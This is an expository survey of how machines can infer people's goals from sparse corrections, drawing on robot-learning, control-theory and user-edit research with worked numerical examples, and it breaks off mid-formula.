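# Inferring intended goals from sparse human corrections

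## What a correction tells and what it leaves out

People who supervise a machine rarely tell it everything they want. They change some of what it does and leave the rest alone, so improving the machine's later behavior requires inferring their goal from those few changes. This problem arises with robot arms that a person can push, writing assistants whose drafts people edit, and software agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as coding on a user's behalf. Here, a correction is any act by which a person changes what a machine is doing or has produced. Each correction takes attention, time and effort, so a record of corrections partly reflects how much effort the person was willing to make.

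Suppose an assistant drafts a report for a client with five faults: a wrong price, a misspelt name, a clumsy paragraph, a badly organised section and a wrong date. The user fixes the price and the name. They notice the clumsy paragraph and the badly organised section but leave both, miss the wrong date, and send the report. The assistant's log contains only the two small edits, so the assistant can't tell from it which of the remaining faults the user tolerated and which they never noticed.

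### Edits, interruptions, takeovers and pushback

An edit supplies an alternative, but an interruption does not. After an edit, the log holds both the old price and the new one, and a program can compare them. If the user had pressed stop while the assistant was still drafting, the log would show that the user preferred half a report to whatever was coming, but not which part was wrong or what should replace it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) likewise treats switching a robot off as a choice between the robot staying where it is for the remaining time and carrying on with its plan. The person never describes the second option, so the learning program has to fill it in from the robot's own plan.

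In a takeover, the person briefly controls the machine directly. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people watch a robot arm sort coloured shapes into matching holes and grab the arm whenever they saw fit. Such a takeover shows the path along which the person led the arm and the moment when they stopped tolerating the robot's own path.

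Pushback is a message telling an agent that its finished turn was wrong or unwanted. A user who writes "The price is out of date" identifies the fault without giving the right figure, while one who writes "this is no good" doesn't even identify the fault. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected real coding sessions from open-source developers and sorted pushback into corrections, rejections and reports of failure. Claude Code users pushed back after about 46% of prompts but interrupted only about one turn in twenty, so most of the correcting in those sessions came in messages sent after the agent had finished its turn.

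The kind of correction a person picks is itself some evidence. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to guide it or instruct it. By the same logic, a user who fixes the price by hand, and does not send the whole draft back, probably thought the rest was close enough to send. (Or typing was quicker.)

Even an edit does not show why the person made it. Dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) note in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that a program can fit the correction perfectly but learn the wrong one of these changes as the goal. Some of the changes may also be accidental. In an example from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a person who pushes a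 robot's arm down to bring a coffee cup nearer the table may tilt the cup without meaning to. The price edit is ambiguous too, because if the new price is higher and rounder than the old one, the edit alone cannot show whether the user wanted the current price, a higher price or a round number.

### Three readings of the same log

To learn from the log, a program needs a way to infer the user's reward function from the edits. The reward function is the rule that scores outcomes by how well they serve the user's goal.

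The literal reading treats the corrected result as exactly what the person wants. For the client report, the target text would then have the right price and name, but also the clumsy paragraph, the muddled section and the wrong date. An assistant trained on that text would learn these three faults as though the user had asked for them.

The comparison reading claims much less, only that the new version is better than the old one. The three remaining faults appear in both versions, so the program draws no conclusions about them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reason for this caution: users may only partly improve a draft, leaving it far from the best text. But this reading also discards evidence, because it doesn't use the fact that the user read the clumsy paragraph and left it unchanged.

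Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) observe in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that most earlier work on robots used one of these two readings and so ignored the person's decision to step in at all. The effort-limited reading starts from that decision, treating a correction, or its absence, as a choice that weighed benefit against effort. Fixing the price took a few keystrokes and may have prevented an argument with the client. Reorganising the section might have taken an hour. Since the user left the section alone, a program may conclude that better organisation was worth less to them than an hour's work that afternoon, though they could still have wanted it quite badly.

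Losey and colleagues formalized this idea for robot arms by defining the person's reward as the task score minus a penalty that grows with the square of the force the person applies. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) adds that if people keep their total effort low, a goal that would make some of their corrections redundant is probably not theirs. For instance, a user who changes the price in both the summary and the table probably cares about both places.

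This reading is easy to confuse with another use of the same log. Misra and colleagues also consider scoring a draft by its edit distance, the number of small changes between the draft and the text the user kept. A draft that the user leaves alone has an edit distance of zero. This method treats the user's effort as a measure of how bad the draft was and makes no allowance for faults that were not worth the effort of fixing. It would rate the client report as nearly perfect, since the user changed perhaps half a dozen characters, and would rate a draft that misspelt the client's name on every page as far worse than one with a section nobody could follow.

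### Why a fault may stay

The effort-limited reading assumes that the person considered whether a fault was worth correcting, but often they didn't. They may have left it because they hadn't noticed it, thought fixing it would take too much effort, couldn't fix it, planned to fix it later, or had given up. They may also have found it acceptable, which is the only one of these reasons that is close to approval.

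The clumsy paragraph is an acceptable fault, because the user saw it and did not mind enough to fix it. The minimal intervention principle in control theory is similar, in that an optimal controller corrects only deviations that interfere with the task. The user did mind the badly organised section, but fixing it was too much work. Editing also takes time in medicine, where software now drafts clinical notes and replies to patients. *For the record*, a review of systems that write up recorded consultations, cites simulation work in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a patient portal in which errors and superfluous detail in the drafts gave physicians more editing to do.

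Medicine also provides the clearest evidence on unseen faults. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians dealt with 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the physicians dealt with the errors inadequately. Together, these figures imply that some physicians edited a draft but left its error in place, as the user does with the client report. An edit somewhere in a text is therefore poor evidence that the person checked the rest. Omissions are probably harder to catch than wrong dates, since the reader has to notice that something is missing.

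A person may also see a fault but be unable to fix it. The user might know that the paragraph is clumsy but not how to write a better one. Sometimes the method of correction is too limited. Ngui and colleagues give the example of wanting to "keep the cup away from the laptop", which concerns two objects on the table and which nobody can express by moving the robot's arm.

Delay is harder to spot in a record, because a fault that someone plans to correct later looks the same as one they accept. Participants in the shape-sorting study tended to let a robot that usually failed go further astray before they stepped in. Wang and colleagues suggest that these participants were giving it the benefit of the doubt until failure was plain, but they proposed this explanation after the fact and the study did not test it. Users of coding agents delay requests for more practical reasons, such as waiting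 until a feature exists before asking for a test of it. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds this kind of delay into a program that imitates users from their recorded sessions. The program also distinguishes between requests dropped because they no longer apply and requests abandoned because the agent has stopped making progress, even though the user still wanted them.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It marked 63% of them as containing a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt indication that anything was wrong. The most common pattern was the walkaway, in which the user ends the conversation abruptly and without explanation, perhaps because they have given up. Another common pattern was the confidence trap, in which the AI gives a wrong answer with complete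 assurance and the user accepts it without noticing the fault. The 79% figure is high partly because many conversations consisted of one question and one answer; among longer conversations, the share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also put 2,000 of the single questions to newer models and found far fewer failures. Nearly all of these were also silent, but that was close to guaranteed because there was no user to respond to the new answers.

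Output that people keep is ambiguous in the same way. Baumann and colleagues found that developers committed 65% of the agent's lines in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code, compared with 56% in sessions where the developer and agent shared the writing. The agent may have done better work in the first group, or the developers may have reviewed the code less closely. Baumann and colleagues don't favor either explanation.

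### Scores and probabilities

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Two corrections are consistent with many reward functions, so researchers give each candidate a probability and revise it as corrections come in. The prior is the probability of a candidate before the correction. The likelihood is the probability that a person with that reward function would have made that correction. Multiplying the two for every candidate and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate given the correction.

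The likelihood requires some account of how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, in which a person picks better options with exponentially higher probability:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here $c$ is the option the person chose, $c'$ runs over all the available options, $r$ gives each option's score, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the highest-scoring option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and at very large values the person almost always picks the highest-scoring option.

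Suppose the user cares about accurate details, so that fixing the price scores 2 after subtracting the effort, and leaving it scores 0. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a fix is $e^2/(e^2 + e^0)$, or about 88%. If the user is instead indifferent to details, the fix only takes effort and scores −1, so the same formula gives 27%. If both possibilities are equally likely at first, the price edit raises the probability that the user cares about details from 50% to 77%. The corrected name, with the same scores, raises it to 91%.

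Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as a description of someone whose choices fall, on average, a fixed distance short of the best and are otherwise as random as possible. It is still in use; for example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to corrections and to switching a robot off. Neither point establishes whether people decide this way when they correct a machine. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on timing, remark that one recent method built on the model improved a robot's behaviour without anyone checking that it matched how people decide to step in.

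The formula also needs a list of the options the person had, which nobody observes. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about this list can lead to worse inferences. For example, the user never saw the wrong date. If a program still enters "fix the date" as an option the user passed over, with the same scores as before, the probability that the user cares about details drops from 91% to 64%. The remedy is to include the attention rate, which is the probability that the person noticed the fault, in the likelihood, but neither the log nor the finished report contains that number.

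## Control theory and the decision to leave an error alone

The effort-limited reading needs an account of which faults are worth correcting. With control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal, someone who knows the benefit of each correction and the effort it takes can calculate which ones to make. The theory's main result on leaving errors alone comes from research on movement. A person who reaches for a cup a hundred times grasps it almost every time, but the arm follows a slightly different path on each reach. In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), Todorov and Jordan argued that the best possible controller would allow the same variation because it doesn't interfere with the goal, an example of the minimal intervention principle.

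### When a correction makes things worse

Reaching for a cup is a redundant task, meaning that many different movements achieve it. When an experimenter knocks someone's arm off course, the person can still complete the task without returning to the original path. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, use this as evidence against an older family of theories, which held that the brain deals with redundancy by planning one detailed path and treating every departure from it as an error. If the brain had only that path to go on, the person couldn't recover without returning to it.

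A deviation that doesn't affect the task can be left alone without harming performance, whereas correcting it takes effort and adds noise. Todorov (2005), in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, points out that an arm resting on a table does not bounce around, but a movement doesn't always end where the person intended. In experiments on muscle force, the standard deviation of the force rises in proportion to its average, so a push twice as strong is also twice as variable. This is called signal-dependent noise.

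A model with two variables is enough to show the harm. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ have to add up to 2 and that nothing else about them matters. (*Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* describes a physical version, in which people steer one cursor that sits at the average position of their two hands.) The controller can add $u_1$ to the first number and $u_2$ to the second, but each adjustment picks up independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times its size. If the sum is too high by $e$, and $r$ is the price of effort, the expected cost is

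$$(e + u_1 + u_2)^2 + (\sigma^2 + r)(u_1^2 + u_2^2)$$

The first term is the squared error that remains on average. The second contains both the noise and the effort, which grow with the square of the adjustments. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best adjustments:

$$u_1 = u_2 = -\frac{e}{2 + \sigma^2 + r}$$

This formula depends on the two numbers only through their sum. When $\sigma^2$ and $r$ are both 0.25 and both numbers have drifted up to 1.1, the sum is 0.2 too high, and the controller lowers each by 0.08. If one number is 1.1 and the other is 0.9, the sum is right and the controller does nothing.

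A controller that corrected each number might return both to 1 in the second case, lowering one by 0.1 and raising the other by 0.1. The sum would still average 2, but noise in the two adjustments would give it a standard deviation of about 0.07. The controller would have used effort to make the adjustments, and a sum that was exactly right would now usually be wrong.

In Todorov and Jordan's fuller simulations of this task, two moving points started 20 cm apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. They always stopped close together, but the place varied a good deal between trials. In another simulation, a single point had to pass through two intermediate targets on its way to a final one. Its path varied least at the intermediate targets, and it varied even less at one of them when the researchers made that target smaller.

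Requiring a controller to do more than the task needs also generally makes it worse at the task. Todorov and Jordan prove that when a controller minimises a weighted sum of several costs, shifting weight from one cost to the others raises the expected value of the cost that lost weight. A controller that has to follow an exact path as well as hit a target will therefore generally hit the target less accurately.

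### The general result

In more complicated tasks, the deviations that matter are harder to identify. An arm halfway through a reach is not yet at the target, so its distance from the target doesn't show whether a deviation matters. Todorov and Jordan instead use the optimal cost-to-go, which is the total cost a system can expect from its present state until the end of the task if it acts as well as possible. A deviation is redundant if it leaves the cost-to-go unchanged.

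The best control then has a simple form:

$$u = -Z^{-1} G^{\mathsf T} g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the cost-to-go and points in the direction where future cost rises fastest. The matrix $G$ describes how the controls move the system, and $Z$ combines the effort penalty with the noise that control adds. For a small deviation, Todorov and Jordan show that both the change in cost-to-go and the strength of the correction depend on the deviation and on the gradient at the new state. If that gradient is zero, the deviation is redundant and the controller makes no correction. If the deviation raises the cost-to-go, the controller resists it. If the deviation lowers the cost-to-go, the same rule magnifies it, because the controller is not tracking its original path.

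The proof covers only small deviations. To test whether the pattern holds for larger ones, Todorov and Jordan generated 100 random control problems and computed the best controller for each. Deviations with larger penalties tended to get stronger corrections at every time step.

The control is also zero when $G^{\mathsf T} g$ is zero but $g$ is not, which makes it harder to infer a goal from corrections. In that case the deviation matters, but none of the available controls can correct it. A person who wants a robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, but can only push the robot's arm, is partly in this position.

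People may not always follow the principle. *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, for instance, reports that people holding an object still with three fingertips also correct some deviations that do not affect the grasp.

### Correcting part of an error

An optimal controller does not fully remove even the errors that matter. Suppose that a fault has size $x$ and that a person corrects it by an amount $u$. The remaining fault costs $q(x-u)^2$, where $q$ is how much the person minds, and the correction takes effort costing $ru^2$. The total is

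$$q(x-u)^2 + ru^2$$

Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-2q(x-u) + 2ru$, which is zero when

$$u = \frac{qx}{q+r}$$

This leaves a fault of $rx/(q+r)$. With $q=4$ and $r=1$, the person corrects 80% of any fault, so a fault of 2 shrinks to 0.4. Removing the remaining 0.4 isn't worth the effort. The penalty for a fault is proportional to its square, so leaving 0.4 adds a penalty of only 0.64, while increasing the correction from 1.6 to 2 would add 1.44 to the penalty for effort.

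Signal-dependent noise makes the best correction smaller still. It adds $q\sigma^2u^2$ to the total, which has the same effect as increasing the effort weight $r$, and the fraction corrected becomes $q/(q+r+q\sigma^2)$. This is the one-step, one-variable case of the rule that Todorov derives for whole movements. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, the person corrects two thirds of the fault instead of four fifths. Noise of a constant size would not change the fraction, because it would be the same however large the correction.

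This already counts against the literal reading. A person who behaves as the formula describes always stops short of what they want, so a program that copies the corrected result will learn a goal shifted toward the machine's original mistake.

### Adding a fixed cost

In the model so far, the user corrects every fault that matters, if only slightly. People who supervise machines don't seem to make such small, partial corrections. Before changing anything, a user has to open the file, find the place and remember what the passage was for. A person supervising a robot may have to put something down and walk over to it. Let $k$ be this fixed effort, which is the same for small and large corrections.

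Leaving the fault alone costs $qx^2$. Making the best correction costs $qrx^2/(q+r)$, plus $k$. The difference between $qx^2$ and $qrx^2/(q+r)$ is $q^2x^2/(q+r)$, so stepping in pays only if

$$\frac{q^2x^2}{q+r} > k$$

Solving for $x$ gives the intervention threshold, $\sqrt{k(q+r)}/q$. With $q=4$, $r=1$ and $k=5$ it is 1.25.

| Size of fault | Saving before the fixed cost | Correction | Fault that remains |
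|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | none | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | none | 1 |
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The person leaves a fault of 1 alone but reduces a fault of 3 to 0.6. The finished work can therefore contain more of a fault that began small than of one that began large, even though the person minds both equally. At the threshold, the best correction jumps from 0 to 1, so the record contains no corrections smaller than 1.

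The threshold depends on all three quantities. Doubling the fixed penalty raises it to about 1.77, while doubling the penalty on effort raises it only to 1.37. If the person minds the fault twice as much, the threshold falls to 0.84.

The fixed cost is an addition to the 2002 model. In the simulation notes for *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, Todorov and Jordan penalise only the squared error and the squared control signals. They note that if $r$ is too large, the best strategy is not to move at all, and they chose values low enough to avoid this. But a heavy penalty on effort discourages corrections of every size, rather than making a person ignore small errors and correct large ones.

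### Where thresholds have appeared before

Fixed costs are standard in models of stock control and investment. A shop that pays the same delivery charge for one box as for fifty won't reorder every time it sells a box. *Optimality of two-parameter strategies in stochastic control (2016)* explains that a fixed charge for each intervention rules out continual small adjustments, so the natural candidate is a two-level policy: wait until stock falls below a level $s$, then order enough to raise it to a higher level $S$. *Irreversible investment with fixed adjustment costs (2018)* proves that a rule of this kind is optimal for its investment problem.

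Stock can also be too high. *Optimal Control of Brownian Inventory Models with Convex Holding Cost (2011)* shows that if adjustments in both directions have fixed costs, the best policy has four levels, $d < D < U < u$. The manager does nothing while stock is between $d$ and $u$, raises it to $D$ if it falls to $d$, and lowers it to $U$ if it rises to $u$. The two adjustments end at different levels, so at least one stops short of the ideal level, much like a partial correction.

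These models describe a quantity that keeps drifting, whereas the threshold of 1.25 applies to a single decision. Someone supervising a robot can wait, because the robot may drift back on its own, though an uncorrected fault may also keep doing damage. A user about to send a report can't wait, so the single-decision calculation fits their situation better.

Models of human movement also use thresholds. In *Intermittent control*, Gawthrop, Loram and colleagues (2011) propose that people controlling a machine or their own body act in separate bursts triggered by events, with continuous control as a special case. In threshold versions of the theory, a burst starts when the error grows large enough. *Intermittent Control in Man and Machine* (2014) adds a minimum time between bursts. If disturbances are large and the threshold is low, the error is always over the threshold by the time the person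 can act again, so they act at regular intervals and the threshold no longer shows in their timing.

*Evidence for an Error Deadzone in Compensatory Tracking* (Wolpert, Miall and colleagues, 1992) measured such a threshold directly. Two men turned a handle to keep a spot on a target while a computer kept pushing it away. The researchers varied the width of an invisible zone around the target within which the screen showed the spot as exactly on target. Narrow zones did not affect performance, presumably because the men were not correcting errors that small anyway. Performance began to suffer once the zone was 1.3 to 3.3 mm wide, depending on the man and the speed of the task.

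That supports a threshold, but not necessarily a fixed cost. The man in the viewing-distance tests could see errors smaller than the ones he ignored, so poor eyesight does not explain the result. Wolpert and colleagues suggest that a cognitive process sets the size of the zone, and they found no simple relation between its size and the difficulty of the task. Their sample of two men and a monkey was too small to establish much more. A fixed cost would produce the same sort of gap, but so might a habit of ignoring errors that are likely to correct themselves.

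There is also evidence that thresholds matter less once a person is in control. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (Fischer, Fleig and colleagues, 2021) fitted several models to recordings of people pointing with a mouse. Models with continuous feedback and noise matched the spread of pointer paths significantly better than an intermittent control model did. This would make sense if most of the fixed effort lies in starting to supervise, because someone with a hand on the mouse has already made that effort.

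### Choosing between separate faults

A draft usually has several faults that a person can fix or leave. In the simplest case, each fix has its own benefit and takes its own effort, and the person makes the fixes whose benefit exceeds the effort. Suppose, measuring both in the same units, that fixing a typo has a benefit of 2 and takes an effort of 1, while fixing a structural flaw has a benefit of 12 and takes an effort of 20. The person fixes the typo, for a net gain of 1. They leave the structural flaw, even though it matters six times as much to them, because fixing it would mean a net loss of 8.

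People therefore correct the faults that are worth the effort of fixing, which need not be the most important ones. A program that ranked this person's concerns by what they changed would put spelling first. It would be assuming that whatever a person leaves alone is irrelevant, which is the converse of the minimal intervention principle. The principle implies only that an optimal controller leaves irrelevant deviations alone. The converse is nearly true in the 2002 model, because every deviation that matters and that the controls can reach gets at least a small correction. It fails when any correction, however small, takes a fixed amount of effort, or when a person must fix a fault entirely or not at all.

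Faults in the same draft can also share an effort that is the same however many of them the user fixes. Suppose that opening the file takes 5 units of effort. The typo alone is no longer worth fixing, because fixing it gains only 1 once the file is open. Now suppose the draft also contains a wrong price, and correcting it has a benefit of 8 and takes 2 units of effort. That gain of 6 justifies opening the file, and the user then fixes the typo as well. The user has left a typo in one draft and fixed an identical one in another, while caring equally about spelling in both. A program that assessed each fault separately would treat the difference as inconsistency or chance.

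A single correction can also remove many errors that nobody has judged. If the user rewrites a whole section, for example, the typos in it disappear with the old text.

### From reaching for a cup to supervising a machine

Nearly all of the movement theory concerns people controlling their own bodies. Fischer and colleagues note that input devices, operating systems and programs come between a computer user and what they control, and that it was unclear how far the theory would apply there. They found that it describes mouse pointing fairly well. Reviewing a report or watching a robot is much less like reaching for an object, and the analogy depends on four assumptions.

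The control-theory account assumes a known goal. Todorov and Jordan give the controller the targets' exact positions in their simulations, although they say that a model could make those positions uncertain. A user, however, may discover what they want only by reading the draft. They might leave a muddled section on Monday because they have not yet decided what the report should argue, and rewrite it on Tuesday once they have. In the formula, that decision would wrongly appear as a change in $q$ or in the costs.

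Optimal control also assumes that the person has finished learning. Most adults have had years of practice at reaching, but much less at correcting a new assistant. A user who thinks a structural flaw would cost 20 to fix will leave it, even if a single instruction would have fixed it at a cost of 3. Todorov and Jordan make a similar point about adaptation: when a person adjusts to altered conditions, the theory predicts behaviour that is optimal for the changes their nervous system has inferred, which may not be the real ones. For supervision, the costs and benefits in the formula must be the ones the user believed in at the time.

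The third assumption is continuous feedback. Todorov and Jordan's main simulations include a sensory delay of 50 milliseconds. Their theory allows for noise in what the controller senses, but not for periods when the controller isn't observing at all. A developer may not look at a coding agent's work for half an hour, by which time the agent may have built a good deal on top of an early mistake. The mistake is then much harder to correct, and the developer never had the chance to correct it while it was still easy.

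Finally, the theory assumes one decision-maker. When someone reaches for a cup, the same person makes the effort and gets the cup. But when a user edits a report for a client, the client is the one who has to read any muddled section, so the user may leave faults that would be well worth fixing if the user were also the reader. The assistant is a third party, because it may respond to a correction or learn from it. Suppose that fixing a typo takes an effort of 1 and brings a benefit of 0.5 per draft. A user who doesn't expect the assistant to learn from the fix will leave the typo alone. If the user expects the assistant to avoid the same typo in the next nine drafts, the total benefit is 5 and the fix is worth making.

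## Working back from a correction to the goal

The formulas for optimal correction start from a known goal and give the correction a person will make. A machine that learns from corrections has to work in the opposite direction, inferring the goal from the corrections. This requires more than one correction, along with assumptions about the person that cannot be checked from any record of corrections.

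### Why one correction is not enough

Suppose a robot holds a cup at position 2, and a person moves it to 0.4. On the literal reading, the person wants the cup at 0.4. On the effort-limited reading, they may want it at 0 but have stopped early because moving it further wasn't worth the effort. Someone with $q/r = 4$ corrects 80% of any fault, so if their goal were 0, they would move the cup from 2 to 0.4.

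Many other goals fit too. If the cup starts at $x$ and the goal is at $g$, the person stops at

$$s = g + \frac{r}{q+r}(x - g)$$

A goal of −0.4 gives the same stop if $q/r = 2$, because the person then covers two thirds of the distance of 2.4. Every goal below 0.4 fits the correction, given a suitable ratio. A second correction from a different starting point separates them:

| Goal | $q/r$ | Stop when the cup starts at 2 | Stop when the cup starts at 4 |
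|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | effort is free | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| −0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.07 |

If the person moves the cup from 4 to 0.8, starting 2 units further away has made them stop 0.4 units further away. They therefore leave 0.4/2, or 0.2, of the error uncorrected, so $q/r$ is 4 and the goal is at 0.

This works only because the robot made two faults of different sizes. If it always held the cup at 2, a thousand corrections would leave the goal as uncertain as one correction did. The goal is identifiable, meaning enough observations would determine it, only when the machine's faults vary.

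The ratio is less certain than the goal, because people also stop short when large adjustments are unreliable. With signal-dependent noise of $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, someone who finds correcting effortless would also correct only 80% of each fault. A program that ignored this noise would still put the goal at 0, but it would wrongly conclude that the person found correcting hard work.

### What an uncorrected fault adds

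Faults that the person leaves alone help to narrow the range of possible values for the fixed cost, $k$. Correcting a fault is worthwhile only if $q^2x^2/(q+r)$ is greater than $k$, and with $q = 4r$ that expression equals $3.2rx^2$. Suppose the person leaves a fault of 1 and corrects a fault of 2. Then $k$ is at least $3.2r$, because they left the smaller fault, and below $12.8r$, because they corrected the larger one. If they also correct a fault of 1.5, the upper limit falls to $7.2r$.

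The lower limit holds only if the person saw the fault of 1. If they missed it, $k$ could be anything from zero to the upper limit, so the attention rate matters a lot when learning from cases where people don't make a correction.

Corrections can't determine the overall scale of a user's values, no matter how many there are. Multiplying $q$, $r$ and $k$ by 10 leaves both the fraction corrected and the intervention threshold unchanged, so a user with values of 4, 1 and 5 behaves like one with 40, 10 and 50. This hardly matters for an assistant with one user, since both sets of values rank every draft in the same order. But when an assistant serves two people who want different things, it can't use their corrections to determine which of them cares more.

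### Improvement minus effort

People don't stop at exactly the best place, so a usable method needs probabilities. The Boltzmann choice model supplies them once its score includes effort:

$$P(c \mid x, \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,[R_\theta(x_c) - R_\theta(x) - E(c)]\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(\beta\,[R_\theta(x_{c'}) - R_\theta(x) - E(c')]\right)}$$

Here $x$ is what the machine produced, $x_c$ is the result after correction $c$, $\theta$ is a candidate goal and $R_\theta$ is its reward function. $E(c)$ is the total effort of making the correction, including any fixed effort that a correction takes whatever its size. Doing nothing is also an option, with no improvement and no effort. The program applies this likelihood to every correction it has seen and to every time the person looked and did nothing.

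In the cup example, ignoring the fixed cost, the formula gives a bell curve centered on the predicted stop. With $\beta = 1$, $q = 4$ and $r = 1$, its standard deviation is about 0.32. One explanation for the move from 2 to 0.4 is a goal of 0 with these values. Another is a goal of 0.4 with no penalty on effort ($r = 0$) and $q = 5$, which makes the two curves equally wide. Both explanations predict the move equally well, so it leaves their probabilities at 50% each. A move from 4 to 0.8 raises the probability of the goal at 0 to 69%, and two more moves like it raise it to 92%.

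Some randomness in people's choices makes the fixed cost easier to estimate. A person who always chose the best option would correct every fault above the threshold and none below it, so their corrections would only put limits on the fixed cost. A less consistent person sometimes corrects a fault just below the threshold and sometimes leaves one just above it, and how often they do each shows how close correcting and leaving the fault are in value. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly excludes perfectly consistent people from its analysis, because randomness is what makes the reward identifiable in its framework.

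But the reward still has no natural unit or zero. Doubling every reward and every effort while halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities the same. As for the zero, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a condition from van der Laan and colleagues that would identify the reward exactly. Somebody must know, from a source other than the person's choices, a way of acting whose expected reward is zero in every situation.

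### How effort entered the likelihood, and left it

Robot arms have usually treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way while the person is pushing and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to push again. Losey and colleagues, building on conference papers that Bajcsy led in 2017 and 2018, treated the push as evidence that the plan was wrong. Their method estimates the path the person wanted by smoothly bending the robot's whole planned path in the direction of the push. It then scores the new path by its reward minus a penalty for its distance from the original, a proxy for the person's effort.

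The robot had to learn while the person was still standing next to it, and the full calculation was too slow. Losey and colleagues therefore approximated the denominator of the likelihood by expanding it around the robot's original path. After that step the effort penalty is the same for every candidate goal, so it drops out of the estimate. What remains is a simple rule:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,[\Phi(\text{corrected path}) - \Phi(\text{original path})]$$

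$\Phi$ lists measurable features of a path, such as how close the cup stays to the table. $\theta$ holds the weight on each feature, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot learns. If the push brings the cup closer to the table, the robot puts more weight on being close to the table.

So a method that began with the effort-limited reading ended up close to the comparison reading. The robot learns that the corrected path was better in certain respects. It does not assume that the person wanted the cup exactly where they let go of it, or estimate how far short they stopped. Losey and colleagues point out that the same rule appears in coactive learning, an older technique in which a user supplies a slightly improved version of the machine's answer.

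In a test of the rule, ten people corrected a robot arm that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or moving it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their pushes than when it only gave way. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 when it learned and 1.7 when it did not. They did not find the learning arm any more predictable, and one participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to switch it into another mode.

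Losey and colleagues ran a second study, with 12 people, on accidental changes. They compared the original rule with a restricted one that updates only the feature a push changed most, on the assumption that people mean to change one thing at a time. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, the restricted rule learned weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle better but learned the height less accurately.

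Jeon and colleagues generalize this work in a framework they call reward-rational choice. To interpret any kind of human feedback, a program needs the set of options the person chose from and a rule that translates each option into something the robot might do. For a push, the options are all the displacements the person could have given the arm at that moment, and the rule extends each displacement to the rest of the path.

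The form makes it easier to see how the readings of a correction differ. The comparison reading assumes the person chose only between the original and the corrected version. If they could have chosen any possible version without effort, they would have picked the one they wanted, apart from some noise, which is nearly the literal reading. The effort-limited reading also considers every possible version, but counts the effort of making each one against it. Jeon and colleagues' own model of physical corrections considers every version but leaves out the effort. If the person moved the cup from 2 to 0.4 and from 4 to 0.8, a model of that kind would average the two stops, put the goal at 0.6, and treat the difference between them as noise.

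### Learning from a sequence of pushes

People often need several corrections to fix one problem, and the early ones can make something else worse. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong end of a table. A person correcting them can push only one arm at a time. The first push sends one arm towards the correct end but squeezes the bag, and the second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape.

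A robot that interprets each push separately will take the first one as a sign that the person doesn't mind squeezing the bag. A robot that waits for the final path avoids this error but can't learn during the task. The final path can also mislead, because someone who can hold only one arm may never get the position and the bag right at the same time.

The 2021 method scores the whole sequence instead. Its score, called the accumulated evidence, is

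$$D(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \alpha^{K-t} R(\xi^t, \theta) - \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{K} \lVert a^t \rVert^2$$

$K$ is the number of pushes so far, $\xi^t$ is the path after push $t$, and $a^t$ is the push itself. The first sum rewards every intermediate path, not just the last one, on the grounds that people won't crush the groceries now to avoid a push later. The factor $\alpha$, which is separate from the learning rate above, gives older paths less weight. The second sum is the effort, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily it is penalized.

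For a given set of pushes, the effort is the same whatever the person wanted. If the robot simply compared values of $D$, effort would cancel out again. It matters because of the denominator, which the method approximates by the best score that any $K$ pushes could have achieved:

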